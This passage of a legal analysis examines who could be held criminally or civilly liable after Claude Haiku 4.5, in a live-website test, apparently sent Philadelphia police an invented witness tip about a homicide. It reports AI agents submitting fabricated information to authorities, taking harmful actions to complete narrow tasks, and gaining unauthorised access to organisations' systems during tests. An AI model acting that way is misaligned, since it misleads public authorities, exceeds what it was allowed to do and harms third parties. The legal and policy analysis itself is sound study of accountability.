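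In the end they reject punishing AI because it would require large changes to criminal law, and less drastic legal measures can bring the same benefits. They prefer modest new offences aimed at people, wider civil liability and a rule that every AI system should have a designated human responsible for it.

If no one at Anthropic had the required knowledge, the tip comes close to being a hard AI crime, but the reasoning behind that category still weighs against convicting the model. Anthropic has admitted that it built the model and ran the test, so the responsible organisation can be identified without the fiction of a machine defendant. Threatening the company with punishment would also deter it more directly than threatening its software. A rule requiring a designated human looks more useful here. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to name someone before the test began, and that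 person would have had a strong reason to ask whether the agent could submit forms.

The argument about condemnation is harder to dismiss, given what the police said about grieving families. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, found that survey respondents wanted to punish AI systems for causing harm, even though they doubted that these systems had the mental states that punishment normally requires or that punishing them would deter anyone. Convicting an AI model might therefore satisfy part of the public, but it is less clear that it would comfort a family, especially when the conviction is for a message that no detective read.

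### Judging an agent by objective standards

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue that AI programs lack intentions but still create risks for other people. Laws that depend on intention would therefore let companies escape responsibility by handing work to software. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do, so that courts don't have to decide what a model knows. A court could presume that an AI intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed and used the AI took reasonable care. In their view, someone who replaces a human worker with a program should owe the public no less care than before.

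Defamation shows why Ayres and Balkin think this is necessary. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot has no state of mind, that claim can never succeed against it, however damaging its output. Ayres and Balkin would instead examine whether the chatbot's designers took reasonable precautions against defamatory output.

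The presumption applies easily to the tip. A reasonable person who typed that message would know they had seen nobody, so the law would treat the model as if it knew. But a court could not use that presumption to convict anyone under Pennsylvania's present statute, because it would replace what the defendant knew with what a reasonable person would have known. That would turn an offence that requires knowledge into something closer to negligence, which only the legislature can do. In practice, this approach directs attention to Anthropic's precautions, above all its failure to rule out form submissions and the 72 days it took to notice one.

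Their premise that AI models have no intentions is open to question. AI agents now carry out long tasks, and developers routinely investigate what a model was trying to achieve. Anthropic's statement that Claude was not "trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal" would be odd if models could not have goals in any sense. A purely objective rule would treat a model that carelessly submitted sample text the same as one that set out to divert a murder inquiry. The police would have the same false tip in both cases, but the second model would be far more dangerous. An objective standard is probably right for deciding who pays, but anyone deciding whether to keep running the model should still want to know why it did what it did.

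### Legal duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that lawmakers could place legal duties on AI agents without granting them the right to own property, the right to sue or the other privileges of a person, although duties and rights usually go to the same entities. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when a user orders them to. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry especially about "AI henchmen". A human subordinate may refuse a criminal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an obedient AI agent has neither reason to refuse.

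Under this proposal, Haiku 4.5 would have had a duty not to send police invented information. No court would try the model for breaching that duty, but the breach would be evidence that its developer was running an agent that did not reliably follow the law. Legislators could penalise running such agents or keep them out of sensitive work. Offences that depend on a state of mind are still a difficulty for the proposal. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that the law could infer an agent's state of mind from its behaviour or use objective standards instead.

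For the tip, a developer could largely avoid the problem by building in a margin of safety. An agent that never tells the authorities it has witnessed something would have stopped before submitting the form, whatever "knowing" means for a language model. This is the proposal's main advantage over any theory of punishment, which applies only after the message has been sent.

The henchman argument fits the Philadelphia case poorly, because nobody ordered the model to lie. Its mistake seems to have been failing to account for where its sample text was going, and an agent that refuses criminal orders might still make that mistake. Training may also be too unreliable to be the only safeguard. Bot Mutiny notes Anthropic's acknowledgement that alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave, is not yet sufficient on its own. A duty to follow the law would also need outside controls, such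 as software that blocks submissions to government websites.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further, describing personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate and assign to meet practical needs, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. For example, a society may need something it can sanction when an AI agent makes contracts. That may be a good reason to give some responsibilities to an agent whose owner has disappeared, but the owner of Haiku 4.5 is well known.

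In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring claims for certain wrongs, mainly so that these systems would have more to gain from peaceful dealings with humans than from conflict. If an AI owned property, a court could seize it, which would answer one objection to Hallevy. Haiku 4.5 owned nothing in July 2026, so a fine would have gone unpaid unless Anthropic paid it.

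In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that humans could use an AI with legal personality as a shield, leaving people it had wronged with a claim against something that could neither pay nor meaningfully suffer a penalty. Anthropic wrote the instructions that let the Philadelphia model submit forms, and convicting the model would give the company something other than itself to blame.

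## Could Anthropic or its staff be convicted?

On the reported facts, a Pennsylvania court probably couldn't convict Anthropic or its staff of making a false report. The offence requires knowledge, and no published evidence suggests that anyone at the company knew on 18 July that an agent was about to write to the Philadelphia police. If internal messages showed that an employee expected it, the answer would change for that employee. Whether it also changed for the company would depend largely on how senior the employee was.

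### Answering for somebody else's act

Section 306 of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Crimes and Offenses* covers people who are guilty because of what somebody else did. The most familiar example is the accomplice, who asks or helps another person to commit an offence "with the intent of promoting or facilitating" it. A friend who writes a false tip for a hoaxer to send is an accomplice.

Nobody at Anthropic could be Claude Haiku 4.5's accomplice. An accomplice has to help another "person", and software isn't a person under the code, so the model committed no offence for anyone to assist. An accomplice can be convicted even if the main offender has immunity or was never convicted, but the prosecution still has to prove that the offence took place. Staff could be accomplices of one another, though. If one engineer had set the agent to lie to the police and a colleague had deliberately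 helped, both would be guilty. The colleague could avoid liability by withdrawing beforehand and warning the police in time.

The innocent-agent rule in Section 306 makes people answerable when they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the forbidden act. Suppose a hoaxer seals a false tip in an envelope and pays a courier to take it to a police station. The hoaxer didn't deliver the tip in person and can't be the courier's accomplice, because the courier has committed no crime. Under Section 306, the hoaxer is still answerable for the false report.

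The rule refers to a person because the courier makes their own choice, and criminal law doesn't usually blame one person for what another freely chooses to do. Objects don't make choices, so someone who mails a false tip commits the offence by their own conduct, even though sorting machines handle the letter for much of its journey.

If an AI model is a tool like the sorting machines, anyone who deliberately uses it to send police a false tip is the offender. The result would be much the same if a court stretched "person" to cover the model, because the innocent-agent rule applies only to someone with the state of mind the offence requires, which for a false report is knowledge. Treating the model as a tool therefore identifies who acted, but a court would still have to decide what that person knew.

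Under section 307, people are as accountable for what they do, or cause to be done, on a company's behalf as if they had acted for themselves.

### Why carelessness isn't enough

The code distinguishes negligence, recklessness and knowledge. A negligent test designer would be one who never thought about police forms but should have, since a random selection of websites is likely to include some where an invented message matters. A reckless designer would have seen the danger and carried on, grossly departing from how a reasonable person would behave. A knowing designer would have been aware that the agent was sending police invented information, or "practically certain" that it would.

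The loose instructions are decent evidence of negligence. They might support recklessness if somebody had raised the risk at a planning meeting and the team had dismissed it. They are very little evidence of knowledge, and a prosecutor can't prove knowledge by proving extreme carelessness. Under section 302, proof of a more blameworthy state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less blameworthy one, so intention is enough where an offence requires knowledge, but recklessness isn't.

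A prosecutor might try to get around this by treating the parts of the offence separately. The clause that best fits the tip, subsection (b)(2) of section 4906, applies the word "knows" to one fact, that the sender has no information about the crime. Whoever designed the test must have realised that an agent that exists only on a computer would have to make up most of what it typed into a form. If recklessness is enough for the rest of the offence, the prosecution would only have to show that the designer ignored a serious risk that the made-up details would reach the police.

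This argument is ingenious but probably fails. "Pretends" describes something people do on purpose, and it is hard to see how anyone could pretend recklessly. A designer who has never heard of a particular killing also isn't aware, in any ordinary sense, of having no information about it. The defence could add that section 302 extends a stated mental element to the whole offence unless the statute distinguishes between its parts. Even on the prosecutor's reading, a jury would need evidence that somebody had considered the risk. The ban on "destructive" submissions could help either side, since it suggests that the designers had thought about harmful messages but also that they had tried to prevent them.

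Federal law makes an exception for executives in some fields, who can be jailed "despite a lack of knowledge of wrongdoing" under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *The New Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global Tech* (2012). The US Supreme Court developed the doctrine for food and drug safety, where Congress had created offences with no mental element and managers had the power to prevent violations. It offers little help to a prosecutor whose statute requires knowledge.

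### Does Pennsylvania accept wilful blindness?

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat deliberately avoiding a fact as equivalent to knowing it. For example, a smuggler who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs can't refuse to look inside and then use ignorance as a defence.

The US Supreme Court defined willful blindness in *Global-Tech* (2011), a patent case, borrowing the idea from criminal law. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The court wrote that such a defendant "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts" (quoted in Childs 2024, *Willful Blindness*). It contrasted this with a reckless defendant, who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one, who should have known of the risk but didn't.

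Federal prosecutors often rely on the doctrine of wilful blindness, and the Third Circuit's model jury instructions for federal trials in Pennsylvania and neighbouring states include one on it (*Mental States*). Legislatures have mostly left the matter to judges. *Willful Blindness* (Simons, 2022) notes that statutes only occasionally provide for the doctrine, and gives the example of a Minnesota law on environmental crimes. Under that law, the steps people took to shield themselves from relevant information can help to establish that they had knowledge.

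Pennsylvania's criminal code gives less support for treating strong suspicion as knowledge. Under one clause of the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it doesn't exist. Pennsylvania left that clause out of section 302, although it copied the clauses on either side almost word for word. The legislature also covered suspicion explicitly in the offence of receiving stolen property, which applies to a person who believes that the goods have "probably" been stolen. The false-report offence has no similar wording.

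Someone who deliberately stayed ignorant could still be convicted. Jurors can infer knowledge from circumstances, and a person who carefully avoids learning a fact usually has a good idea of what it is. A Pennsylvania judge would probably let a prosecutor argue that the avoidance was evidence of actual knowledge. It is less certain that the judge would tell jurors to convict a defendant who strongly suspected the truth but didn't know it.

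The question may not matter for the tip, because Anthropic seems to have been looking for problems. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and ending with "lower-risk" ones, such as the random-website test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes how the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that the first scan had flagged.

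Putting a risky test at the back of the queue might be poor judgement, but it isn't a deliberate effort to stay ignorant, whereas an email telling staff not to open the web-test transcripts would be.

### A test on live websites, with a gap in its rules

The code has no exemption for research. A test setting helps a defendant only if it affected what they knew or intended. For example, it could help an engineer who believed the agent was working on copies of websites. Anthropic's staff would struggle to claim that belief, since the test was designed to use real pages.

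Permission from the police would have made a bigger difference. Companies that hire people to break into their own computers normally agree to it in writing first, and section 311 makes consent a defence if it removes an element of the offence or prevents the harm the law targets. If the Philadelphia police had agreed to receive test messages, nobody would have been pretending to give them information. But the department didn't know about this test until October.

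A defendant could also ask a judge to dismiss the case under section 312, which covers trivial infractions. The judge must dismiss it if the conduct neither caused nor threatened the harm the law is meant to prevent, or if the harm was too slight to deserve a conviction. The police account would help the defendant, since the tip was marked as spam and, as Novaknown reports, no person reviewed it.

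The prosecution would answer that the tip entered the records of a real homicide case, and that a false sighting "threatens" harm even if, by luck, none results. A judge could reasonably rule either way. A judge who dismissed the case over the prosecution's objection would have to give written reasons, so other developers could at least learn from the ruling how the law might apply to them.

Anthropic's instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, which makes the designers look less careful but doesn't show that they expected a false tip or approved of one. A delivery firm that lets its drivers choose their own routes hasn't authorised them to speed. A clear ban would have given the defence better evidence, but the prosecution would have had the same difficulty proving knowledge with or without one.

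### How a company commits a crime in Pennsylvania

Section 307 allows a corporation to be convicted in three situations, and its rules for minor and regulatory offences are much broader than those for serious ones.

A company is guilty of a summary offence, the least serious kind, when an agent commits it on the company's behalf and within the scope of their job. The same rule covers offences outside the criminal code if the legislature plainly meant them to apply to corporations. "Agent" here means a director, officer, employee or other "person authorized to act" for the company, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. The rule also doesn't cover the false-report offence, which is a misdemeanor inside the criminal code.

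A company can also be guilty of failing to perform a specific duty that the law imposes on corporations. That rule doesn't apply to sending a tip, which is an act rather than a failure to act.

For everything else, the prosecution must show that the board of directors or a high managerial agent "authorized, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated" the offence while acting for the company. The Pennsylvania Superior Court (1979) described this form of liability as "confined to" wrongdoing in which the board or sufficiently senior people took part. In the same case, it upheld the conviction of a company whose officers had already been convicted over the same dealings, so punishing the individuals doesn't prevent the company from being convicted too.

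Every officer of a corporation is a high managerial agent. So is anyone else with enough responsibility that their conduct "may fairly be assumed to represent the policy" of the company. At Anthropic, the term would include the chief executive and might include whoever decides which tests can use the live internet. It probably wouldn't include an engineer who wrote the instructions for one test.

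Courts have to decide case by case which employees the term covers, as the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-229* recommends for Hawaii's version. Job titles may be a poor guide at an AI company, where a fairly junior researcher can launch thousands of agents in an afternoon.

The Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Com. v. Penn Valley Resorts, Inc* (1985) shows how the rule works when the senior person is also the wrongdoer. In May 1981, 60 students from a New York college held a dinner dance at a rural Pennsylvania resort. The resort's president, Edwin Clancy, knew beforehand that most of them were under the drinking age of 21. He tended the open bar himself for most of the evening and kept giving whiskey to William Frazer, aged 20, after Frazer was visibly drunk.

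When Frazer's friends tried to keep him from driving, Clancy stopped them from calling the police, took Frazer's keys from one friend and gave them back to Frazer. The friend took the keys again, but gave them up when Frazer said he was looking for a gun. Frazer hit a bridge a few miles away and died. His blood alcohol was 0.23 per cent.

A jury convicted the company of involuntary manslaughter, reckless endangerment and two counts of unlawfully supplying alcohol. On appeal, the company argued that a corporation isn't a "person" who can commit manslaughter, and that its board had never condoned what Clancy did. Judge Hester rejected both arguments. A corporation is a person for criminal purposes, and it is criminally responsible for what a high managerial agent does within the scope of the job, whether or not the board approves. The company had to pay $10,000 for the manslaughter and one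 dollar for each alcohol count.

Anthropic therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that its directors knew nothing about a web test. But Clancy poured the drinks, handed over the keys and could see the state Frazer was in, and the main charges in that case required only recklessness or gross negligence. To convict Anthropic over the tip, a prosecutor would have to find a senior manager as directly involved as Clancy was, and would also have to prove knowledge.

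### What "recklessly tolerated" means

Under this phrase, a manager's recklessness alone doesn't make the company guilty. The manager has to tolerate "the commission of the offense", and sending false information without the required knowledge isn't an offence.

If an Anthropic engineer had been sending police hoaxes through test agents, and a vice-president had heard about it and done nothing, the company would be guilty, because the engineer knew the reports were false and the vice-president was reckless in letting them continue. In the actual case, no one is known to have done what the engineer does in this example.

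A prosecutor could argue for a looser reading, in which "offense" means only the forbidden conduct and a manager's recklessness supplies the mental element. Oddly, the company could then be guilty of an offence requiring knowledge although nobody in it had that knowledge, and it would be easier to convict than any of its employees. Pennsylvania courts construe criminal statutes strictly, so they would probably reject that reading. *Penn Valley* doesn't settle the point, because Clancy committed the offences himself.

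Due diligence wouldn't be a formal defence, because section 307 allows it only for summary offences and offences outside the code. For those, any employee's conduct could otherwise make a company guilty. To use the defence, the company must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the responsible senior manager took proper care to prevent the offence. The defence would add little where the prosecution must already prove that senior people were involved, since a manager can hardly be both reckless and diligent about the same risk.

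Anthropic could still use evidence of its precautions to dispute recklessness. The formal defence would matter a great deal if Pennsylvania passed a separate statute on AI agents that made companies liable for their employees' conduct.

### The broader federal rule

Federal courts attribute crimes to companies much more readily. The turning point was *New York Central v. United States* (1909), a case about a railroad and one of its managers who had been convicted of paying illegal rebates to shippers. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (1991) explains that the statute expressly covered offences by a carrier's directors, officers and agents.

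The Supreme Court rejected the railroad's argument that it was unconstitutional to punish a company, and through it innocent shareholders, for an employee's crime. Companies handled most of the country's commerce by then, and the court thought that exempting them would remove the only effective means of control.

Later courts turned this into a general rule. A company is guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be junior, and the company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the conduct. Critics object that the rule comes from the law of damages, where someone has to bear a loss, and has little to do with blame. Many would prefer a test based on senior management's conduct, which is roughly what Pennsylvania has.

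The federal rule could matter for the visa applications, which went to a federal department. Even if it applied in Pennsylvania, it wouldn't solve the main problem with the tip, because it widens the group of people whose knowledge counts against a company but still requires that somebody in that group knew.

*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) went further by allowing jurors to combine what different employees knew. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. A customer repeatedly presented several cheques at once, each below that figure but together above it, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. A federal appeals court in Boston approved the instruction and upheld convictions on 31 counts. It reasoned that companies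 divide information among employees and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

A prosecutor could try to combine what Anthropic's employees knew. One knew that the test used live sites, another that the instructions allowed forms, and a third that Haiku 4.5 makes things up when it has nothing to report. Together they knew that an agent might send invented information to a real organisation. But nobody knew the most important fact, that the organisation would be a police department, and combining their knowledge can't supply it. The bank case was different because the tellers saw every withdrawal as it happened.

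Other federal courts have also been wary of the theory. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government prove a contractor's guilty knowledge in a civil fraud case by combining pieces of information held by innocent employees. Section 307 leaves even less room for the theory in Pennsylvania, because liability depends on what the board or a high managerial agent did.

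### Treating the model as part of the company's mind

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa who co-wrote the 2017 warning about AI as a legal shield, has proposed a way to hold companies liable when no employee is guilty. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he argues that companies will become harder to punish as software replaces the employees whose guilt the law relies on. He proposes that courts sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and as intending what its automated systems decide.

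The idea comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the brain. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory. They concluded that the notebook's contents are among Otto's beliefs because he uses it as his memory.

Diamantis applies the same reasoning to companies. If a lender uses software instead of loan officers to decide who gets a loan, the lender should answer for the software's decisions as it would have answered for the officers'. His test in *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) attributes an algorithm's acts to a company if the company controls the algorithm and seeks to benefit from it.

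Anthropic easily meets that last test, because it built the model and ran the evaluation for its own purposes. So if Haiku 4.5 could know, in the legal sense, that it had seen nobody, Anthropic would have known it too, and the company might be guilty even if no employee was. If stored data counted as knowledge, and Anthropic's servers recorded the test as it ran, the company would have "known" about the tip on 18 July, 72 days before any human there did.

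The tip is a rather poor example of an extended mind, however. Otto trusts his notebook and acts on it, whereas Anthropic wasn't relying on the invented sighting for anything. The small model was producing sample text in a test, which makes it closer to something the company was examining than to something it was thinking with. The argument would be much stronger for the systems Anthropic uses to run its business, including the Claude-based scan of its transcripts, whose results employees relied on.

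Treating every transcript as corporate knowledge from the moment it is stored could also make false reports harder to discover, because a cautious lawyer might advise companies to keep fewer transcripts. Anthropic found the tip because it had kept the transcripts and went back to look. A court could limit the rule to information that a company had good reason to retrieve, but that would bring the test closer to negligence.

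Another objection is that the proposal is unfair to shareholders, who would pay for an offence that no human intended or noticed. Diamantis could reasonably reply that under the federal rule shareholders already pay for crimes by junior employees, even when senior managers had told those employees to obey the law. Pennsylvania would still need legislation to adopt the proposal, because Section 307 refers to directors and high managerial agents, and Haiku 4.5 is neither.

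### Four versions of the facts

The table applies the present Pennsylvania law to what happened and to three variations.

| Version | Individual staff | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The facts as reported | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Staff told the model to send false tips | Guilty | Guilty only if senior management was involved or recklessly tolerated it |
| Managers knew of earlier false submissions and let the test run | Probably not guilty | Arguable, but probably not guilty |
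| The test continued after 28 September | Not guilty over the July tip, at some risk over a later one | The same |

On the facts as reported, the people who ran the test didn't know about the tip on 18 July, and learning about it on 28 September couldn't retrospectively supply the knowledge the offence requires. The heavier charges of unsworn falsification and tampering with records don't help a prosecutor, because they also depend on what the sender knew or believed. Silence between 28 September and 7 October wasn't a second false report, because under section 301 a failure to act is punishable only where the offence expressly covers it or another law imposes a duty to act.

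An engineer who told the model to send false tips would be guilty, just like a person who typed the tip by hand. That would be true even if the model chose the wording or the homicide, because the engineer would know that whatever it sent was invented. A research purpose, such as finding out whether police filters catch AI-written tips, might persuade a judge to be lenient but isn't a defence.

If the engineer acted alone and in secret, Anthropic would probably not be guilty under Pennsylvania's rule but might well be guilty under the federal one. If a vice-president had approved the plan, the company would be guilty under *Penn Valley* even if the board was not involved. The conviction would hurt Anthropic far more than the fine, which would be small for such a minor offence.

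**Managers knew of earlier false submissions and let the test run.** Of the 20 visa applications, only the one from May could have alerted managers before 18 July, and only if they had found out about it by then. Even then, it might have given them little warning about false statements. Novaknown quotes Anthropic's explanation that in a related test Claude "mistakenly submitted the form instead", because it expected another confirmation page. That suggests the model can't tell when a form is final, which is a different fault from making up evidence.

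A prosecutor would also point to the hacking incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The disclosure came 12 days after the tip, so it can't have put anyone on notice, but managers may have known about the underlying problem earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to its models' willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. It says the company had described this tendency in previous system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model. If any of those predated the web test, managers had written evidence that Claude might do harm to finish a job.

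Anthropic would reply that those were different tests. The four incidents it had identified by September all arose in cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. Models without their usual cyber safeguards were trying to break into computers, and a configuration error had given the models internet access. A manager could not have learned from those incidents that Haiku 4.5, asked to try out ordinary webpages, would claim to have witnessed something near a killing. In its October report, Anthropic also called the newer behaviours "significantly less severe" than the hacking.

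The reply is convincing on knowledge but weaker on recklessness. Anthropic could say that it hadn't expected its models to reach the internet in the hacking tests, but everyone involved in the web test knew that they would. A manager who had read about Claude cutting corners and still approved an agent that could submit forms on random live sites was taking a risk that a jury might call serious.

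Even so, the prosecution could show only recklessness, which isn't enough for the false-report offence when the defendant is an individual, and is enough for the company only on the looser reading of section 307. The outcome could change if the earlier submissions had been frequent false police tips. A manager who had seen one every week and left the test unchanged could hardly deny being practically certain that another would follow.

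Anthropic "terminated the automated testing process responsible for the submission" on 28 September, according to a police statement quoted by Novaknown. If it had continued the test, that wouldn't have made anyone guilty of the July offence, and running the test wouldn't have been a crime in itself. Any new criminal liability would have depended on whether an agent sent another false tip.

If one did, a manager who had left the instructions unchanged would look plainly reckless. Knowledge would be harder to prove. If each further day of testing carried a 2 per cent chance of a false police tip, the chance of at least one would be about 87 per cent after 100 days and more than 99 per cent after 300. A manager planning to run the test for a year could then be practically certain that it would produce a false tip.

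Courts are unlikely to accept that kind of statistical certainty on its own. Car executives know that some of their cars will kill people, but prosecutors don't charge them with knowingly killing anyone. A prosecutor would have a stronger case with evidence about a shorter period, such as an engineer's warning that the agent was working through police websites that week. If the manager read the warning and then told staff to stop checking the transcripts, a jury might well infer that the manager knew what staff would find.

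## Who could sue over a false tip, and for what?

Probably nobody could win damages over the tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent, because it seems to have caused no loss beyond a little staff time. There is decent evidence that Anthropic was careless, but a claimant must also show a loss. If detectives had acted on the tip, some people would have suffered real losses, but Pennsylvania law would make most of those hard to recover.

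### Negligence without a guilty mind

Someone suing for negligence in Pennsylvania must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused them actual harm. Civil law is mainly about who should bear a loss, so a driver who hits a cyclist while daydreaming has to pay for the injuries even if they meant no harm.

People who create a risk generally owe a duty of care to those they could foreseeably hurt. In less familiar situations, Pennsylvania courts weigh five factors from *Althaus v. Cohen* (2000), including the relationship between the parties, the social value of the conduct and how foreseeable the harm was. A claimant's most useful precedent is probably *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves had stolen employees' personal data from a hospital group and used it to file fraudulent tax returns. The state Supreme Court held that the employer owed its staff a duty because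 it had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it without proper security, and that they could claim for purely financial losses.

Like UPMC, Anthropic created a risk, in its case by sending agents to strangers' websites. Anthropic would reply that UPMC had required its employees to hand over their data, while Anthropic had no dealings with anyone in Philadelphia. The argument that Anthropic owed a duty is stronger for the police, whose form the agent filled in, than for people further removed from the test.

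The best evidence of breach is that the instructions, as ABC News reported, left the agent free to submit forms. A line forbidding this, or a software block, would have been easy to add. Anthropic could point to the precautions it took, but a jury could easily find them inadequate.

The ten weeks without detection would help a claimant only with losses that earlier detection would have prevented, because slow monitoring can't have caused a message that had already gone out. A claimant also couldn't use Anthropic's decision in October to turn off live internet access to prove carelessness in July. Pennsylvania's rules of evidence exclude later safety improvements for that purpose, so that defendants aren't afraid to make them. A claimant could still use the change to rebut an argument that such a precaution was impractical.

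The negligence claim fails for lack of harm. No investigator read the tip, and the city's only visible loss is the time staff spent in October searching the records and dealing with Anthropic. A court can award a token sum without proof of harm for some deliberate wrongs, such as trespass on land, but not for negligence. Anyone who did find a loss would normally have two years to sue, until 18 July 2028.

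### An "AI agent" is not a legal agent

Under vicarious liability, an employer is legally responsible for careless acts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it took every reasonable precaution. If a temporary worker at Anthropic had typed the same tip as part of the job, anyone harmed could have sued the company for the worker's carelessness.

Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit this rule, although the industry commonly calls such systems agents. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises judge-made law, and courts often follow it although it doesn't bind them. Section 1.04 defines a person as an individual, an organisation, a government body or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. The official commentary excludes computer programs,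 treating them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

Anthropic therefore can't be vicariously liable for the model's carelessness, but because the model is a tool, Anthropic also can't argue that it was pursuing its own business. Employers can make that argument to avoid liability for an employee who abandons the job to do something personal, such as a delivery driver who takes the van to a party.

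A claimant could still sue Anthropic over its own precautions, or hold it vicariously liable for the human staff who designed the test. Those routes are enough in this case because the instructions had an obvious gap. They would not be enough if a developer had written thorough instructions, blocked submissions and checked the results daily, and an agent had still found a way to send a false tip. If a careless human worker had sent it, the company would be liable, but with software there might be no careless person for the claimant to point to. Ayres and Balkin's principle that replacing a worker with a program shouldn't reduce the care owed to the public is meant for cases like this.

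### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability could fill the gap because it makes a defendant pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Pennsylvania courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The law has also long applied it to people who keep wild animals, and some lawyers have compared AI to wild animals. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, judges consider how likely and serious the harm is, how common the activity is, and whether reasonable care could remove the risk.

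The rule would almost certainly not cover testing an agent on ordinary webpages, because blocking submissions would have removed most of the danger. A claimant would have a better argument if the agent had been built to break into computers and tested with a live internet connection. The developer could still argue that proper isolation makes such testing safe, which would bring the case back to negligence.

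Product liability is a separate form of strict liability. Pennsylvania adopted it in *Webb v. Zern* (1966), and it makes the seller of a defective product pay for physical harm to people or their property. The main obstacle here is that Anthropic sells access to Haiku 4.5 but hadn't supplied the model to anyone for the July test; it was using the model itself. Courts have extended the rule to companies that lease out products, but leasing a product to others is different from using it in-house.

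Courts also haven't settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed design-defect claims over a chatbot app to proceed, so the idea is no longer far-fetched. But a product liability claim over the tip would fail even if a court accepted everything else, because wasted police hours aren't physical harm. Product liability fits better where a developer supplies a model to an outside testing company and the agent damages a stranger's equipment during the test.

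### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in a civil case that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule (Assembly Bill 316, California Civil Code section 1714.46) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It would apply to Anthropic, which both developed and used Haiku 4.5.

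The California Legislature's staff analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), describes the bill as "largely preemptive" because the autonomy defence "has not been legally tested". The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had tried to use that defence. Both could be right if defendants had raised it without getting a ruling.

The analysis gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and badly injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian has to prove all the elements of negligence, including that the company's testing was inadequate, but the company can't avoid liability by saying that the software decided to accelerate. The tip resembles this example on breach, but nobody in the tip case is in the position of the injured pedestrian.

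TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked "strict liability" by removing arguments about foreseeability and careful design. The enacted text addresses much of that objection by letting defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

Courts may find it awkward to separate the defense the statute bars from the one it allows. Anthropic couldn't argue that the model acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have predicted a model inventing a witness account when asked for example tasks. In practice, the two arguments may rely on much the same evidence. The staff analysis suggests that the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but the statute expressly allows evidence on foreseeability, and a judge would normally give the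 statute's words priority. For the tip, Anthropic's argument is rather weak anyway, because a claimant need only show that some kind of harmful submission was foreseeable, not this particular message.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, made an early attempt to use the law when it sued OpenAI in California on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint cites section 1714.46 to head off the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

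AB 316 takes away a defense, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI broke the law. California's computer-crime statute covers people who act knowingly, so the complaint alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The nonprofit may also have found a way to sue over small losses. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, saying that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident, and it wants an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. An organisation that had spent time responding to the Philadelphia tip might try a similar claim, but an injunction would achieve little now because Anthropic has already ended the test.

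### Could AB 316 apply to a Pennsylvania claim?

Section 1714.46 doesn't expressly require the harm to occur in California. Someone in Philadelphia could sue Anthropic in San Francisco and ask the court to apply the section. California judges choosing between two states' laws look at each state's interest in the dispute. California has an interest in how its companies use AI, and Pennsylvania has no obvious policy of protecting an autonomy defence, so the request would have a fair chance of succeeding.

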